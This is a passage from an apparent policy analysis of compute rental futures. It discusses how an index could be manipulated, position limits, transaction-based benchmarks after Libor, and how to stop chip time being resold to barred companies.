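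Settling on the average of a whole month makes this more expensive, because the operator would have to keep its price high for 30 days and lose $144,000 in rent. It would still make a profit. If the exchange also limited each trader to 1,000 contracts, the gain would fall to $36,500, less than the lost rent. According to EconoTimes, the Hyperliquid Policy Center asked for such position limits, along with market surveillance and published rules for each index.

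An index based on completed rentals would be safer than one based on advertised prices. Banks manipulated Libor, once the world's most important interest-rate benchmark, by submitting false estimates of their borrowing costs. Regulators have since replaced it in the US with a rate based on real transactions. Transaction data for compute is hard to get because the largest deals are private. The CFTC asks whether exchanges should have to arrange access to information from every operator whose prices enter an index. Index providers would also have to keep such data from traders until publication. According to CME Group, the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, so the rules for Silicon Data's indices would have to keep the two businesses separate.

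### Resale to barred users

An operator that refuses to rent chips to a barred company may still serve it if an approved customer resells the time. The remedy depends on what is resold. For a capacity claim, the operator should check the holder's identity again before the job starts, because the claim might have had several owners. The operator should also be able to refuse a job and keep the payment, because otherwise it has a financial reason not to check.

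An operator can keep control over transfers, as Amazon does by running every resale through its own system. Private lending is harder to stop, because an approved customer can keep the claim in its own name, run a barred company's program and pass on the results. Contracts could ban this and make the customer liable, but the operator would need some evidence of whose job it was running.

The regulator can block a permit transfer to a barred account by refusing to record it. Cash-settled futures pose less of a risk because buying them doesn't give a barred company access to chips. The usual checks against money laundering and sanctions evasion would still apply, and the CFTC asks whether compute needs stricter ones.
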